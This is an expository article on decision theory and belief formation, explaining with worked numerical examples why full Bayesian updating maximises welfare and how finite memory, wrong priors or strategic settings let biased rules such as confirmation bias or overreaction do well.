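# When a biased belief-formation rule can beat Bayesian updating

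## What would it mean for a biased rule to beat Bayesian updating?

Bayesian updating is the standard account, in statistics, economics and much of philosophy, of how beliefs should change when evidence arrives. An agent starts with a probability for each possibility and adjusts these probabilities according to how likely the evidence would be if each possibility were true. People often depart from this rule. *Welfare Comparisons for Biased Learning* (Frick, Iijima and Ishii, 2021) lists departures documented in experiments, including overconfidence, reacting too weakly or too strongly to news, and confirmation bias, the tendency to interpret evidence as supporting what one already believes.

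Economists call departures from Bayes' rule biases. In most economic models, a belief affects an agent's payoff only through the action it leads to, so a biased rule beats Bayesian updating when an agent who follows it can expect a higher payoff than one who follows Bayes' rule. This cannot happen under ideal conditions. The proof is short, and exceptions could arise where its premises fail.

### Evidence, odds and a choice between two actions

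Suppose an engineer must either run a machine or repair it, without knowing whether it is sound or faulty. Decision theorists call the unknown fact the state. In state 1 the machine is sound, and in state 2 it is faulty. Before any test, state 1 has probability π, and its prior odds are ρ = π/(1 − π). A probability of one half therefore gives odds of 1, and three quarters gives odds of 3.

A test result is a signal, an observation that is more probable in one state than in the other. The probability of signal x is f(x | 1) in state 1 and f(x | 2) in state 2. The likelihood ratio is L(x) = f(x | 1)/f(x | 2). A ratio above 1 is evidence for state 1, a ratio below 1 is evidence for state 2, and the evidence is stronger the further the ratio is from 1. If 70% of sound machines and 30% of faulty ones produce a given result, its likelihood ratio is 7/3, or about 2.33.

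Bayes' rule sets the probability of state 1 after signal x at πf(x | 1) divided by the total probability of x. The probability of state 2 has the same denominator, so dividing the one by the other removes it and leaves the rule in its odds form:

posterior odds = ρ × L(x)

If several signals arrive, and they are independent of each other in each state, the agent multiplies by each likelihood ratio in turn.

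For the choice itself, Compte (2023), in *Belief formation and the persistence of biased beliefs*, uses a payoff table with a single parameter γ between 0 and 1:

| | State 1 | State 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Action 1 (run) | 1 − γ | 0 |
| Action 2 (repair) | 0 | γ |

An agent who assigns probability p to state 1 expects a payoff of p(1 − γ) from action 1 and (1 − p)γ from action 2. Action 1 is better when the odds p/(1 − p) exceed the threshold Γ = γ/(1 − γ). If γ = 0.6, repairing a faulty machine is worth 1.5 times as much as running a sound one, so Γ is 1.5. The engineer should run the machine only if the probability that it is sound is above 60%.

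### Welfare, and a worked example

Welfare is the agent's expected payoff before any signal arrives, computed with the true probabilities:

W = π(1 − γ) × Pr(action 1 | state 1) + (1 − π)γ × Pr(action 2 | state 2)

In this formula, the agent's beliefs affect welfare only by changing how often the agent takes the right action in each state.

Suppose the two states are equally likely, so ρ = 1, γ is still 0.6, and the engineer has one test that is right 70% of the time in either state. Each combination of a signal and an action adds a fixed amount to welfare. For instance, running the machine after a signal for state 1 yields 0.4 when the state is 1, which adds 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.14.

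| | If the agent takes action 1 | If the agent takes action 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Signal for state 1 | 0.14 | 0.09 |
| Signal for state 2 | 0.06 | 0.21 |
| Both signals together | 0.20 | 0.30 |

An agent who ignores the test must take the same action in both rows. Action 2 is the better choice and gives welfare of 0.30. After a signal for state 1, a Bayesian agent has odds of 2.33, above the threshold of 1.5, and runs the machine. After a signal for state 2, the odds are 0.43, below the threshold, and the agent repairs it. Welfare is then 0.14 + 0.21 = 0.35.

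A common way to model an agent who misjudges the strength of the evidence is to raise the likelihood ratio to a power c, so that the posterior odds are ρ × L(x)^c. Frick and colleagues use a more general form of this model. The agent overstates the evidence when c is above 1 and understates it when c is below 1.

| Rule | Odds after a signal for state 1 | Odds after a signal for state 2 | Welfare |
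|---|---|---|---|
| Prior-only | 1 | 1 | 0.30 |
| Bayes' rule (c = 1) | 2.33 | 0.43 | 0.35 |
| Exaggeration (c = 3) | 12.70 | 0.08 | 0.35 |
| Playing down (c = 1/4) | 1.24 | 0.81 | 0.30 |

The exaggerating agent is very overconfident but loses nothing, because odds of 12.70 and 2.33 are both above 1.5. The cautious agent never reaches 1.5, so it always repairs and gains nothing from the test. Any power above about 0.48 gives the same welfare as Bayes' rule here, because a distortion matters only when it changes an action.

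Whether a distortion changes an action depends on the stakes. If γ rises to 0.8, Γ is 4, and the Bayesian's 2.33 no longer justifies running the machine. An agent who always repairs has welfare of 0.40. The exaggerating agent, at 12.70, still runs the machine after a signal for state 1 and has welfare of only 0.35, so that agent would have done better without the test. Whitmeyer (2023), in *Blackwell-Monotone Updating Rules*, describes the general pattern. An agent who underreacts, meaning that their belief lies between the prior and the Bayesian posterior, never does worse than with no information, since the only possible mistake is to miss a good reason to switch actions. An agent who overreacts can switch without good reason, and for any such agent there are decision problems with arbitrarily large losses.

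The overconfident engineer also shows why welfare has to be calculated with the true probabilities. With odds of 12.70, that engineer is 93% sure of the state after every test and so expects a payoff of about 0.46, but the true expected payoff is 0.35. If welfare were calculated from the agent's own beliefs, anyone could raise it simply by becoming more certain. Frick and colleagues therefore evaluate welfare as an outside observer who knows how the signals really arise. Whitmeyer does much the same, and notes that if actions were valued with the distorted belief, the mistake would affect both the agent's choice and the value assigned to its results.

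Averaging over the possible signals matters as much as the choice of probabilities, because true evidence can mislead in a particular case. *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry* (Pettigrew 2024) gives an example. Someone thinks that sun, wind and rain are equally likely. Staying in is worth 8, and going out is worth 14 in sun, 6 in wind and 1 in rain. On the prior, going out is worth 7 on average, so staying in is better. The person then learns, correctly, that it will not rain, which raises the expected value of going out to 10, and goes out. If it turns out windy, the person gets 6, while a neighbour who refused to update and stayed in gets 8. Before the news, however, learning whether it will rain and then choosing has an expected value of 9.33, compared with the neighbour's 8. A biased agent's better result in one outcome is therefore not evidence that the bias is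 better on average.

### Why nothing beats the full Bayesian

The full Bayesian is an agent who has the correct prior, knows how signals arise and uses every one of them. Suppose some other rule leads the agent to take action a(x) after signal x. Its welfare is a sum with one term for each signal:

- if a(x) = 1, the term is πf(x | 1)(1 − γ);
- if a(x) = 2, the term is (1 − π)f(x | 2)γ.

No rule can make a term larger than the larger of these two amounts. The full Bayesian takes action 1 when ρL(x) exceeds Γ. Multiplying out the fractions turns this condition into πf(x | 1)(1 − γ) > (1 − π)f(x | 2)γ, so the full Bayesian takes action 1 exactly when action 1 gives the larger term. The full Bayesian therefore gets the maximum after every signal, and any other rule can only tie or do worse. The same holds if x is a long sequence of signals or if the other rule involves a coin toss. Frick and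 colleagues call the superiority of correct Bayesian learning in their basic model trivial.

The proof also shows that welfare falls by the gap between the two amounts for each signal after which the biased agent acts differently from the full Bayesian. In the engineer's case, repairing after a signal for state 1 lowers welfare by 0.14 − 0.09 = 0.05, which is the whole difference between 0.35 and 0.30.

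### Savage and Blackwell

In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage proved a related but different result. If an agent's preferences among acts satisfy certain coherence conditions, the agent chooses as if maximising expected utility with some probability function. Compte and Postlewaite (2012) stress in *Belief Formation* that this theorem is about choices, and that people need not have precise probabilities in their heads for it to hold. More important here, the probabilities are the agent's own, and Savage's conditions do not make them match the real frequency of faulty machines. A coherent engineer with a wrong prior maximises expected utility using the wrong probabilities, and so can have low welfare as defined above.

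Savage also proved that free information never has negative value for such an agent. Wheeler, in *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too*, quotes Savage's reason: "the person is free to ignore the observation". The best-known version of the proof is in a three-page note from 1967 by the statistician I. J. Good. Its central step is that a sum of maxima is never smaller than the maximum of the sums. In the engineer's table, an agent who doesn't look at the signal gets the larger column total, 0.30, while one who looks gets the larger entry in each row, for a total of 0.35.

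Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, traces the argument further back, to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson. Hosiasson gave two versions. The first assumes that the probabilities guiding a bettor equal the true frequencies, and shows that the better-informed bettor actually wins at least as much over a run of bets. The second drops that assumption and shows only that the better-informed bettor expects to win at least as much, so a claim about welfare needs the assumption made in the first.

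Good compares having evidence with having none, while the statistician David Blackwell, in *Comparison of Experiments* (1951), compares two sources of evidence. He calls one experiment more informative than another if, in every decision problem, an agent can use the first to achieve any pattern of expected losses across the states that is achievable with the second. Blackwell proved that this holds whenever the second experiment is a noisy copy of the first, and that with two states it holds only then. A noisy copy is therefore never more useful than the original. For example, if a clerk reverses one in eight of the engineer's test results at random, a test that was right 70% of the time becomes right 65% of the time, and the Bayesian's welfare drops from 0.35 to 0.325.

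Blackwell's ranking holds for agents who make the best use of what they see, but fails for most others. Whitmeyer gives an example with stakes equivalent to the engineer's. A coarse test leaves the Bayesian probability of state 1 at 0 a third of the time and at 3/4 otherwise. A finer test splits the favourable result into two equally likely ones, with probabilities of 5/8 and 7/8. All three favourable figures are above 60%, so a Bayesian runs the machine after any of them and has welfare of 0.40 with either test. Another agent always moves only halfway from the prior of 1/2 to the Bayesian answer. With the coarse test, this agent reaches 5/8 after the favourable result and correctly runs the machine. With the finer test, the agent reaches only 9/16 after the weaker favourable result, which is below 60%, and repairs a machine that is worth running. The better test therefore lowers this agent's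 welfare from 0.40 to about 0.392.

Whitmeyer proves that this result does not depend on the particular numbers. Among all rules that turn the Bayesian posterior into a belief in a fixed way, Bayes' rule is the only one under which more information never hurts in any problem and strictly helps in some. This is a new argument for Bayes' rule, but it does not rank rules by welfare. An underreacting agent can still have exactly the same welfare as the Bayesian in a particular problem, as the first table of rules showed for powers between 0.48 and 1.

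### The premises of the proof

The proof rests on six premises. The agent keeps all the information, has the correct prior, knows how the signals arise and carries out the choice without error. The payoffs do not depend on the agent's beliefs, and nobody else reacts to those beliefs. A biased rule can give the agent higher welfare than Bayes' rule only if at least one of these premises fails.

Full Bayesian updating rests on the easily overlooked assumption that an agent can condition on the whole sequence x without effort or forgetting. An agent with limited memory cannot do this and has to act on some summary of x.

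A wrong prior can be enough to make a biased rule outperform Bayes' rule. Suppose the engineer with γ = 0.6 starts from odds of 4 in favour of a sound machine, but the true odds are 1. Bayes' rule then gives odds of 9.33 after a signal for state 1 and 1.71 after a signal for state 2. Both exceed 1.5, so the engineer always runs the machine and has welfare of 0.20. If the engineer instead cubes the likelihood ratio, the odds after a signal for state 2 fall to 0.31, so the engineer repairs the machine after that signal and welfare returns to 0.35. Exaggerating the evidence compensates for trusting the prior too much. This does not contradict the proof, because an agent with the wrong prior is not a full Bayesian.

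Knowing how signals arise is a stronger requirement than knowing that they are true. Pettigrew gives a case, simplified from a puzzle by Timothy Williamson, with four equally likely positions arranged in a circle. In each position the agent learns only that the truth is that position or one of its two neighbours. At position 1 the agent learns "4, 1 or 2", concludes that an even number has probability 2/3, and accepts a bet on even that pays 4 if right and loses 6 if wrong. The position is odd, so the agent loses 6, and the agent loses in the same way at every other position. Someone who ignored the message would have turned down the bet and lost nothing. The message is true each time, but the agent conditions only on its content and overlooks that "4, 1 or 2" arrives only at position 1, which reveals the position exactly. An agent who understood the process that produces the messages would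 win every bet. An agent with a misspecified model, one that gives the true process no probability, also fails to meet the requirement of knowing how signals arise.

The proof assumes that the agent acts on its beliefs without error. A full Bayesian has the right odds, but may still fail to collect the larger term if it takes the wrong action by mistake or misreads the threshold. When such errors are possible, the best belief to hold is not necessarily the accurate one.

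The other two premises concern the payoffs. In the table above, the payoff depends only on the action and the state. Compte mentions charms and amulets, which may calm their owners or help them concentrate. If a belief has such effects, two agents who take the same action in the same state can receive different payoffs, and the sum in the proof omits part of their welfare.

The argument can also fail because of how other people respond, even when the agent's own beliefs are flawless. Wheeler describes a game by the economist Martin Osborne in which two players are unsure which of two equally likely states holds. While both are ignorant, the second player has a safe move that is best whatever the first player does, the first player chooses the best response to it, and each earns 2. If the second player learns the state and the first player knows this, the second player will always prefer one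 of two riskier moves, depending on the state. The first player expects this and switches to a protective action, which leaves the second player with at most 1.5. Privately ignoring the information would not help the second player, because the loss comes from the first player knowing that the second is informed.

### Three baselines

The meaning of "better than Bayes" depends on which agent the rule is compared with. The full Bayesian is the most demanding standard. The least demanding is the prior-only rule, which ignores all signals and acts on the prior. With a correct prior, its welfare is the larger of π(1 − γ) and (1 − π)γ. A rule with lower welfare than this harms its user, who would be better off ignoring the signals.

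The constrained Bayesian falls between the two, keeping only a coarse memory of the signals but using the true probabilities to compute the posterior from that memory. The proof of optimality still holds when the memory replaces the signal. Compte uses this version, in which the agent compares the two amounts for each possible content of the memory and takes the action with the larger one. No other rule that works from the same memory can do better. Compte and Postlewaite use such an agent to isolate the effect of memory, without assuming that real people could calculate the posteriors. They also point out that the gap between the constrained and the full Bayesian depends on the memory being finite. With a continuum of memory positions, an agent could store the current posterior and update it after each signal with no loss.

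The baselines differ with as few as two tests. Suppose the engineer has γ = 0.6 and even prior odds, and runs two independent tests that are each right 70% of the time. The full Bayesian runs the machine only if both results favour state 1, because one result each way leaves the odds at 1. Welfare is 0.371. Now suppose the engineer's only record is a flag that goes up at the first result for state 1 and stays up. The flag is up with probability 0.91 in state 1 and 0.51 in state 2, a likelihood ratio of 1.78, so the constrained Bayesian runs the machine if the flag is up and repairs it otherwise. Welfare falls to 0.329, which is still above the prior-only rule's 0.30.

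A third engineer remembers only the latest result and cubes its likelihood ratio. This engineer has welfare of 0.35, more than the constrained Bayesian with the flag and less than the full Bayesian. The advantage over the constrained Bayesian comes entirely from the better memory, because an engineer who remembered the latest result and applied Bayes' rule without cubing the ratio would also have welfare of 0.35.

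## How should an agent with a small memory process signals it understands?

The flag and the latest test result each take one bit of memory, but the engineer's welfare was 0.329 with the flag and 0.35 with the latest result. Welfare therefore depends on how an agent updates its memory as well as on the memory's size. In the late 1960s, engineers and statisticians began to study the best way to update a small memory. Economists later noticed that an agent who updates in the best way shows several familiar biases.

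### The finite-memory problem

In the standard version of the problem, the agent's memory can be in one of m mental states. After each signal, a transition rule selects the next mental state from the current one and the new signal, sometimes using a random draw. When the agent has to act, it knows only its current mental state. Within each state of the world, the signals are independent, and the agent knows exactly how likely each one is.

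A memory with a continuum of positions could hold the current odds, and Compte and Postlewaite point out that updating them requires neither the number of signals so far nor the probabilities of signals that did not arrive. But the odds can take infinitely many values. For example, with even prior odds and tests that are right 70% of the time, the odds are 7/3 raised to the power of the lead, which is the number of results for state 1 minus the number for state 2.

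A finite memory has to merge some of these values. Suppose the highest mental state stands for a lead of two or more. If a result for state 2 arrives, the agent should step down if the lead was two and stay if it was three or more, but its memory doesn't record which it was. Merging these leads does no harm at first, because the best action is the same for both, but it makes decisions worse once further signals arrive.

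The transition rule must also stay the same over time. *Statistical Inference with Limited Memory* (Berg, Ordentlich and Shayevitz, 2023) describes what happens without this condition. The information theorist Thomas Cover designed a rule with four mental states whose error falls to zero, and another researcher later reduced the number of states to three. The agent alternately looks for unbroken runs of results for state 1 and for state 2, and changes its guess only when a run is complete. The required runs get longer at a rate that lets true confirmations continue forever while false ones eventually stop. The agent must therefore know how many signals have arrived, and keeping that count takes unlimited additional memory.

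### The lowest possible error

Hellman and Cover (1970), in *Learning with Finite Memory*, found the lowest long-run probability of error for any fixed transition rule. Let g be the largest likelihood ratio of any signal divided by the smallest. If the two states are equally likely, the lowest error is

1 / (1 + g^((m − 1)/2))

For tests that are right 70% of the time, g is (7/3)/(3/7), or about 5.44. The lowest possible error is then 30% with two mental states, 15.5% with three, 3.3% with five and 0.6% with seven. These limits hold however many tests the agent runs, whereas the full Bayesian's error falls toward zero as signals accumulate.

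Berg and colleagues sketch the proof, which is easiest to follow for an agent who moves one step at a time. Over a long period, the agent must step up from one mental state to the next as often as it steps back down. Signals that send it up are at most 7/3 times as common in state 1 as in state 2, and signals that send it down are at least 3/7 times as common. Each step up can therefore multiply the odds of state 1 by at most (7/3)², or about 5.44. Five mental states have four steps between them, so the odds at the two ends differ by a factor of at most 5.44⁴, or about 879. If this factor is split evenly, the odds are 29.6 to 1 for state 1 at the top and 29.6 to 1 for state 2 at the bottom. An agent who always acted from one of the ends would then be wrong one time in 30.6, which is the 3.3% in the formula.

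For a prior probability π of state 1, Hellman and Cover's general formula is

[2√(π(1 − π)g^(m−1)) − 1] / (g^(m−1) − 1)

It holds as long as g^(m−1) is at least the prior odds in favour of the likelier state. If the prior odds are higher, the bound implies that no use of the memory can beat the prior-only rule. For example, an engineer with two mental states and prior odds of 6 gains nothing even from an endless series of tests that are 70% accurate, because g^(m−1) is only 5.44.

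### A near-optimal design

The obvious design for an agent with five mental states, numbered from −2 to 2, is to move up one after every test result that favors world state 1 and down one after every result that favors world state 2, staying put when it can't move further. If each test is right 70% of the time, this agent is wrong 11.8% of the time. Its odds in the two end states are as extreme as the proof allows, but it spends too much time near the middle, where it is wrong more often.

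Under Hellman and Cover's remedy, an agent at either end who gets a contrary signal leaves that end with only a small probability. The long-run error for 70% tests depends on that probability as follows.

| Probability of leaving an end after a contrary signal | Long-run error |
|---|---|
| 1 | 11.8% |
| 0.1 | 4.6% |
| 0.01 | 3.4% |
| 0 | 15.5% |

As the agent's chance of leaving an end falls toward zero, the error approaches 3.3% but never reaches it. At exactly zero, the error jumps to 15.5%, because the agent stays forever at whichever end it reaches first, and that is the wrong one 15.5% of the time. An agent who leaves rarely has usually returned many times, so its position reflects a much longer history. Because of this jump, there is in general no best design, although designs can get arbitrarily close to the bound.

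When signals differ in strength, the agent should move only on the strongest signal for each state. Suppose half of the engineer's tests are right 90% of the time and the other half 70%. With three mental states and very sticky ends, the engineer's error is 5.9% if she moves on every result and 1.2% if she moves only on the 90% tests. The weaker results are real evidence, but each one moves the memory as far as a strong result would. If signals are abundant, the agent loses nothing by waiting for a strong one. An ordinary tally uses memory less efficiently. Berg and colleagues note that a tally of favourable results also needs a count of all results, so the number of mental states needed to track k results grows with k².

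When stakes are unequal, the best rule includes a further bias, even with two mental states. The engineer with γ = 0.6 and even prior odds, who remembers only the latest result, has welfare of 0.35. Suppose this engineer, when the memory points to repair, disregards four in ten of the results that favour running the machine. Long-run welfare rises to 0.355, the most that two mental states can give. The engineer now misses more sound machines but runs fewer faulty ones, and faulty ones matter more.

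The random draw can substitute for a great deal of memory. Suppose sound machines pass 99.99% of tests and faulty ones pass 40%. An engineer who goes by the latest result is wrong 20% of the time, because faulty machines pass so often. If the engineer switches to "faulty" at every failure but switches back after only one pass in a hundred, chosen at random, the error rate falls to 0.8%. Hellman and Cover (1971), in *On Memory Saved by Randomization*, proved that for any memory size, there are problems in which every rule of that size without random draws is hardly better than a coin toss, while a randomised rule with two mental states is almost always right.

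In *The Effects of Randomization on Finite-Memory Decision Schemes*, Hellman (1972) holds the problem fixed and varies the memory size, which makes randomisation look less important. For each problem, a fixed number of extra bits lets a rule without random draws outperform the best randomised rule, whatever the size of the memory. These bits are a negligible share of a large memory, but they may be most of a small one.

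### Biases that follow from the best transitions

Hellman and Cover measure error after an unlimited number of signals. *Bounded Memory and Biases in Information Processing* (Wilson, 2014) instead assumes that learning stops in each period with a small fixed probability, η, and that the agent must then act. The working paper of the same title (Wilson, 2003) covers the case of two equally likely states, two equally strong signals and an odd number of mental states.

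A best rule exists when the agent has a fixed chance η of having to act after each signal. If η is small, the agent starts in the middle mental state, moves one state after each signal, and rarely leaves either end. As η approaches zero, the probability of leaving an end after a contrary signal also approaches zero, but more slowly, and the payoff approaches the one implied by Hellman and Cover's bound. Suppose there are three mental states, signals are right 70% of the time, and the agent is equally likely to leave either end after a contrary signal. If the agent expects 100 signals, the best probability of leaving is about 13%, and it can expect to switch ends about twice before it has to act. If it expects 10,000 signals, the best probability is about 1.4%, and it can expect to switch about 20 times.

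Over short periods, this agent disregards good evidence against its current view. Wilson proves that the agent would not want to behave differently, even if it could reconsider after every signal. Learning is equally likely to stop in every period, so all periods look the same to the agent, and the plan that was best at the start is still best in each mental state. In the extreme states, the agent is indifferent between leaving and staying after a contrary signal, so it is willing to randomise. The agent may want to depart from its original plan if it has a known deadline or discounts future payoffs.

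The order of the evidence also matters. If an agent with five mental states receives two results for state 1 and then two for state 2, it reaches the top mental state and will probably finish there. If the order is reversed, it will probably finish at the bottom. A full Bayesian would return to the prior in both cases. Wilson shows that early signals have too much influence over short periods and recent signals have too much over long ones, since the agent eventually leaves the end it reached first. An agent could weigh all signals equally only if it remembered more about them. The agent is slow to leave the top and bottom states, which gives early signals their extra influence but also makes its final decision more reliable on average.

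Two agents with the same transition rule can move further apart after seeing the same evidence. Suppose one starts at −1 and the other at 1, and the results favour state 2, state 1, state 1 and state 2, in that order. The first agent drops to −2 at once, while the second falls to 0 and then climbs to 2. Each probably stays there. Both are now more convinced of their original view, although the evidence is evenly balanced. Wilson compares this with a 1979 experiment by Lord, Ross and Lepper, in which supporters and opponents of capital punishment read the same studies and both groups became more convinced. In the model, neither agent misreads a signal, and both use the best rule for their memory.

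Wilson also derives overconfidence after little evidence and underconfidence after much. When η is close to zero, each step multiplies the odds by 5.44, which is what two 70% results would justify. After one favourable result, an agent who started in the middle has odds of 5.44, while a full Bayesian has 2.33. After six favourable results in a row, the Bayesian has odds of 161, but the agent cannot go above 29.6. The agent's odds are still correct given what it remembers. It does not know whether one signal has arrived or a thousand, and 5.44 is the right figure on average over all the histories that lead to that mental state.

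If the strongest signal for one state is more informative than the strongest signal for the other, the agent appears to overreact to the weaker signal and underreact to the stronger. For example, if their likelihood ratios are 9 and 1/2, a step in either direction changes the odds by a factor of 18 in the limit. The agent balances the two directions by making one end easier to leave than the other, and each mental state then reflects how many signals of each kind it usually takes to reach it. In Wilson's (2014) *Supplement to "Bounded Memory and Biases in Information Processing"*, asymmetric signals can also make some mental states between the ends sticky, but only in one direction. The supplement also proves that an extra mental state always raises the payoff if η is small enough, but an extra state can be useless if learning is likely to stop soon.

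These biases let the agent outperform one with the same five mental states that reacts to every signal. As η approaches zero, the biased agent's error approaches 3.3%, while the other's approaches 11.8%. A full Bayesian would still do better than both, because its error would vanish.

### More than two possible states

*Learning in a Small/Big World* (Leung, 2024) models an agent with M mental states facing N possible states of the world, where N can be any number and M is usually at least as large as N. The agent guesses the state in every period to maximize its long-run average payoff, but it never observes its payoffs. No signal rules out any state, and no two states produce signals with the same probabilities.

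With more than two states, it is not always clear what a signal supports. Leung gives an example with three states and three signals.

| | Signal a | Signal b | Signal c |
|---|---|---|---|
| State 1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| State 2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| State 3 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

No signal has its highest probability in state 2, so an agent who counted each signal as evidence for the state where it is most probable would never find evidence for state 2. Leung instead has the agent assign each signal to a state at random, in proportion to the signal's probability in each state. Signal a, for example, counts as evidence for state 2 with probability 0.4. In state 2, the agent finds evidence for state 2 in 36% of periods and for each of the other states in 32%. In states 1 and 3, the agent also finds evidence for the true state most often.

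With this device, Leung shows that the loss relative to a full Bayesian shrinks at least exponentially as M/N grows. When M is not much larger than N, the best rule may never guess some of the states. This is most likely for a state that is improbable to begin with or has weak evidence for it, but it can happen even when all the states are alike. Leung applies the result to someone who judges their own ability and a teammate's from the team's results. If this person is confident and has little memory, it can be best never to consider that their own ability is low and to learn only about the teammate. The person then blames the teammate for every bad run, however long it lasts. Two people with the same prior and the same endless evidence can also disagree forever because one has more mental states. These results identify some features of the best transition rule, but Leung does not work it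 out in full.

### Remembering only the latest signal

Jehiel and Steiner (2019), in *Selective Sampling with Information-Storage Constraints*, study an agent who can draw as many signals as it likes but can keep only the last one. After each signal, the agent either acts on it or forgets it and draws again. Delay costs nothing. If the agent stops after signal x with probability b(x), its final signal in a given state is x with probability

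b(x)f(x | state) / (sum of b(y)f(y | state) over all signals y)

A higher stopping probability for a signal therefore makes the agent more likely to act on it.

In Jehiel and Steiner's example, an investment pays 1 in good times and −2 in bad times, which are equally likely. A signal is right 90% of the time. An agent who acts on the first signal, investing only if it is good, has an expected payoff of 0.35. After a good signal, investing is worth 0.70, but forgetting the signal and repeating the procedure is worth 0.79. A second good signal leads to the same decision, while a bad one is as likely to prevent a loss of 2 as to forgo a gain of 1. But the agent shouldn't discard every good signal, since it would then never invest. The best policy is to accept every bad signal and about 65% of the good ones, which raises the expected payoff to 0.36. Under this policy, an agent about to invest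 expects 0.78 whether it goes ahead or starts again. Jehiel and Steiner prove that this kind of indifference holds for every optimal policy.

Their formula for the final signal also gives the long-run behaviour of the engineer with two mental states, who ignored four in ten favourable results. In both problems, the agent makes up for a poor memory by being selective about what enters it. Jehiel and Steiner derive confirmation bias in the same way. A signal that agrees with the prior leaves the agent better informed than one that conflicts with it, so the agent is more willing to stop after a signal that agrees. Slow decisions therefore tend to be less accurate, because a long search usually means the agent did not expect the state.

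An agent who can choose where to look for evidence may need to remember even less about what it has found. Brody, Friston and colleagues (2026), in *The adaptive nature of confirmation bias*, consider two hypotheses and a continuous range of sources, such as newspapers with different leanings. The source that minimises the probability of error is neutral when the hypotheses are equally likely and leans further towards the favoured hypothesis as the agent becomes more confident. If p is the probability of one hypothesis before the agent consults the best source, and q is the probability afterwards, then

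q(1 − q) = p(1 − p)c

where c is a constant below 1 that depends on how far apart the hypotheses are. The right-hand side is the same for both outcomes. Whatever the source reports, the agent ends up equally confident, and the outcome only determines which hypothesis it favours. After n consultations, its belief depends on n and on the last outcome, and all the earlier outcomes are irrelevant. With the separation that Brody and colleagues use in their illustrations, and even priors, the error is 31% after one consultation, 5.4% after ten and 1.1% after twenty.

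The result depends on the rules of quantum probability, which Brody and colleagues apply to sources whose outcomes have no joint probability distribution. The order in which the agent consults two such sources can therefore change its conclusion. The equation above depends on the formula that these rules give for how often each source favours each hypothesis. Brody and colleagues also assume that a source with every degree of leaning is available and that no source is deceptive.

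The agent saves less memory than it seems to, because it has to know n both to interpret the last outcome and to choose the next source. It therefore relies on an outside count, much as Cover's agent did. Brody and colleagues emphasise that the error falls exponentially, but Berg and colleagues' account of standard hypothesis testing shows that this is also true for a full Bayesian with ordinary repeated signals. The advantage is that the error falls faster. Brody and colleagues plot a comparison with a single weak source, which gives a positive result 47% of the time under one hypothesis and 58% under the other.

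### What the agent has to know

A full Bayesian who stores the current odds needs only the likelihood ratio of the latest signal to update. An agent with only a few mental states needs more information. To decide whether a signal with a ratio of 7/3 is strong enough to change its mental state, it must know whether stronger signals are common enough to wait for. To choose how readily it leaves its extreme mental states, it must know the prior, the stakes, the frequency of each signal in each state of the world and, in Wilson's version, the probability that learning will stop.

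Mistakes about these quantities can greatly increase the error rate. Suppose sound machines pass 85% of tests and faulty ones pass 55%, the two are equally likely, and both kinds of error matter equally. The lowest error with five mental states is 4.4%. To approach it, the engineer has to leave the "sound" end 48 times as readily as the "faulty" end, because even faulty machines pass more often than they fail. An engineer who leaves both ends equally readily drifts towards "sound" whether the machine is sound or faulty, and is wrong about 35% of the time, even if they understand each result and draw the correct posterior from the final mental state.

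Leung shows that some of this knowledge becomes unnecessary as memory grows. A single series of designs brings the loss to zero for every prior and every set of payoffs, although each design still depends on the signal probabilities. Jehiel and Steiner suggest that trial and error or evolution could set the stopping probabilities, but the resulting probabilities might not be exactly right for any one problem. Compte and Postlewaite doubt that people could adjust their transitions to each problem. They find it reasonable to assume that people can judge what a particular observation means, but implausible that they also know how likely the other possible observations were, or how many more will arrive before a decision is due.

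## What is the Bayesian rule when weak signals are dropped and memory is coarse?

People may be unable to redesign their memory for each problem, so Compte fixes one memory for all problems and asks what an agent should conclude from its contents. The agent ignores weak signals, records only which state each remaining signal favours, and keeps a short running score. In the benchmark case, the agent also has the correct prior and knows how the score behaves in each state. This makes it a constrained Bayesian, and its best rule has a short formula.

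### What the agent notices and remembers

Compte measures a signal's strength by its likelihood ratio if the signal favours state 1, and by the inverse of that ratio if it favours state 2. The agent processes signals with a strength of at least 1 + β and ignores weaker ones, which is called censoring. Suppose β is 0.5, so the threshold is 1.5, and the engineer's test has four possible results.

| Result | Probability if sound (state 1) | Probability if faulty (state 2) | Strength | Effect on memory |
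|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear pass | 0.40 | 0.15 | 2.67 | One step up |
| Marginal pass | 0.27 | 0.23 | 1.17 | None |
| Marginal fail | 0.23 | 0.27 | 1.17 | None |
| Clear fail | 0.10 | 0.35 | 3.50 | One step down |

The memory is a ladder of mental states numbered from −K to K, and the agent starts at 0. It works like the simple five-state design described earlier, except that only processed signals move the agent. A clear fail moves the agent as far as a clear pass, even though the fail is stronger evidence. Compte makes the memory this coarse because judging the strength of evidence seems much more demanding than judging its direction. He also sketches a richer version in which very strong evidence moves the agent two steps.

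p11 is the share of processed signals that point to state 1 when state 1 is true, and p22 is the corresponding share for state 2. A sound machine gives a clear pass in 40% of tests and a clear fail in 10%, so p11 is 0.40/0.50 = 0.8. A faulty machine gives a clear fail in 35% of tests and a clear pass in 15%, so p22 is 0.35/0.50 = 0.7. Compte calls a problem regular if both shares are above one half, as they are here. In a regular problem, the agent tends to move up the ladder when the machine is sound and down when it is faulty.

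Only the shares matter in the long run. If clear results became half as common but their shares stayed the same, the agent would need twice as many tests to make the same moves.

### Where the agent ends up

Compte assumes that the agent processes a very large number of signals before acting. The probability of each mental state then follows from the balance between steps up and steps down, as in Hellman and Cover's proof.

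Let φ1(s) be the long-run probability of mental state s when state 1 is true. Steps up from s occur at the rate φ1(s) × p11, and steps down from s + 1 occur at the rate φ1(s + 1) × (1 − p11). Setting the two rates equal gives

φ1(s + 1) = r1 × φ1(s), where r1 = p11/(1 − p11)

Each mental state is therefore r1 times as likely as the one below it, so the probability of mental state s is proportional to r1^s. In state 2, signals move the agent up with probability 1 − p22, so by the same argument the probability of s is proportional to r2^s, where r2 = (1 − p22)/p22.

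In the example, r1 is 0.8/0.2 = 4. With five mental states (K = 2), the weights from bottom to top are 1/16, 1/4, 1, 4 and 16, which add up to 21.31, so an engineer with a sound machine is in the top state with probability 16/21.31, or 75%. For a faulty machine, r2 is 3/7 and the weights are 5.44, 2.33, 1, 0.43 and 0.18, so the engineer is in the bottom state with probability 58%.

In 1972, Hellman derived the same weights for this ladder, which engineers called a saturable counter. The weights are derived by assuming endless signals, but Compte calculates that with five mental states, ten processed signals are enough to bring the probability of being at or above any given step within four percentage points of its long-run value, whatever p11 and p22 are.

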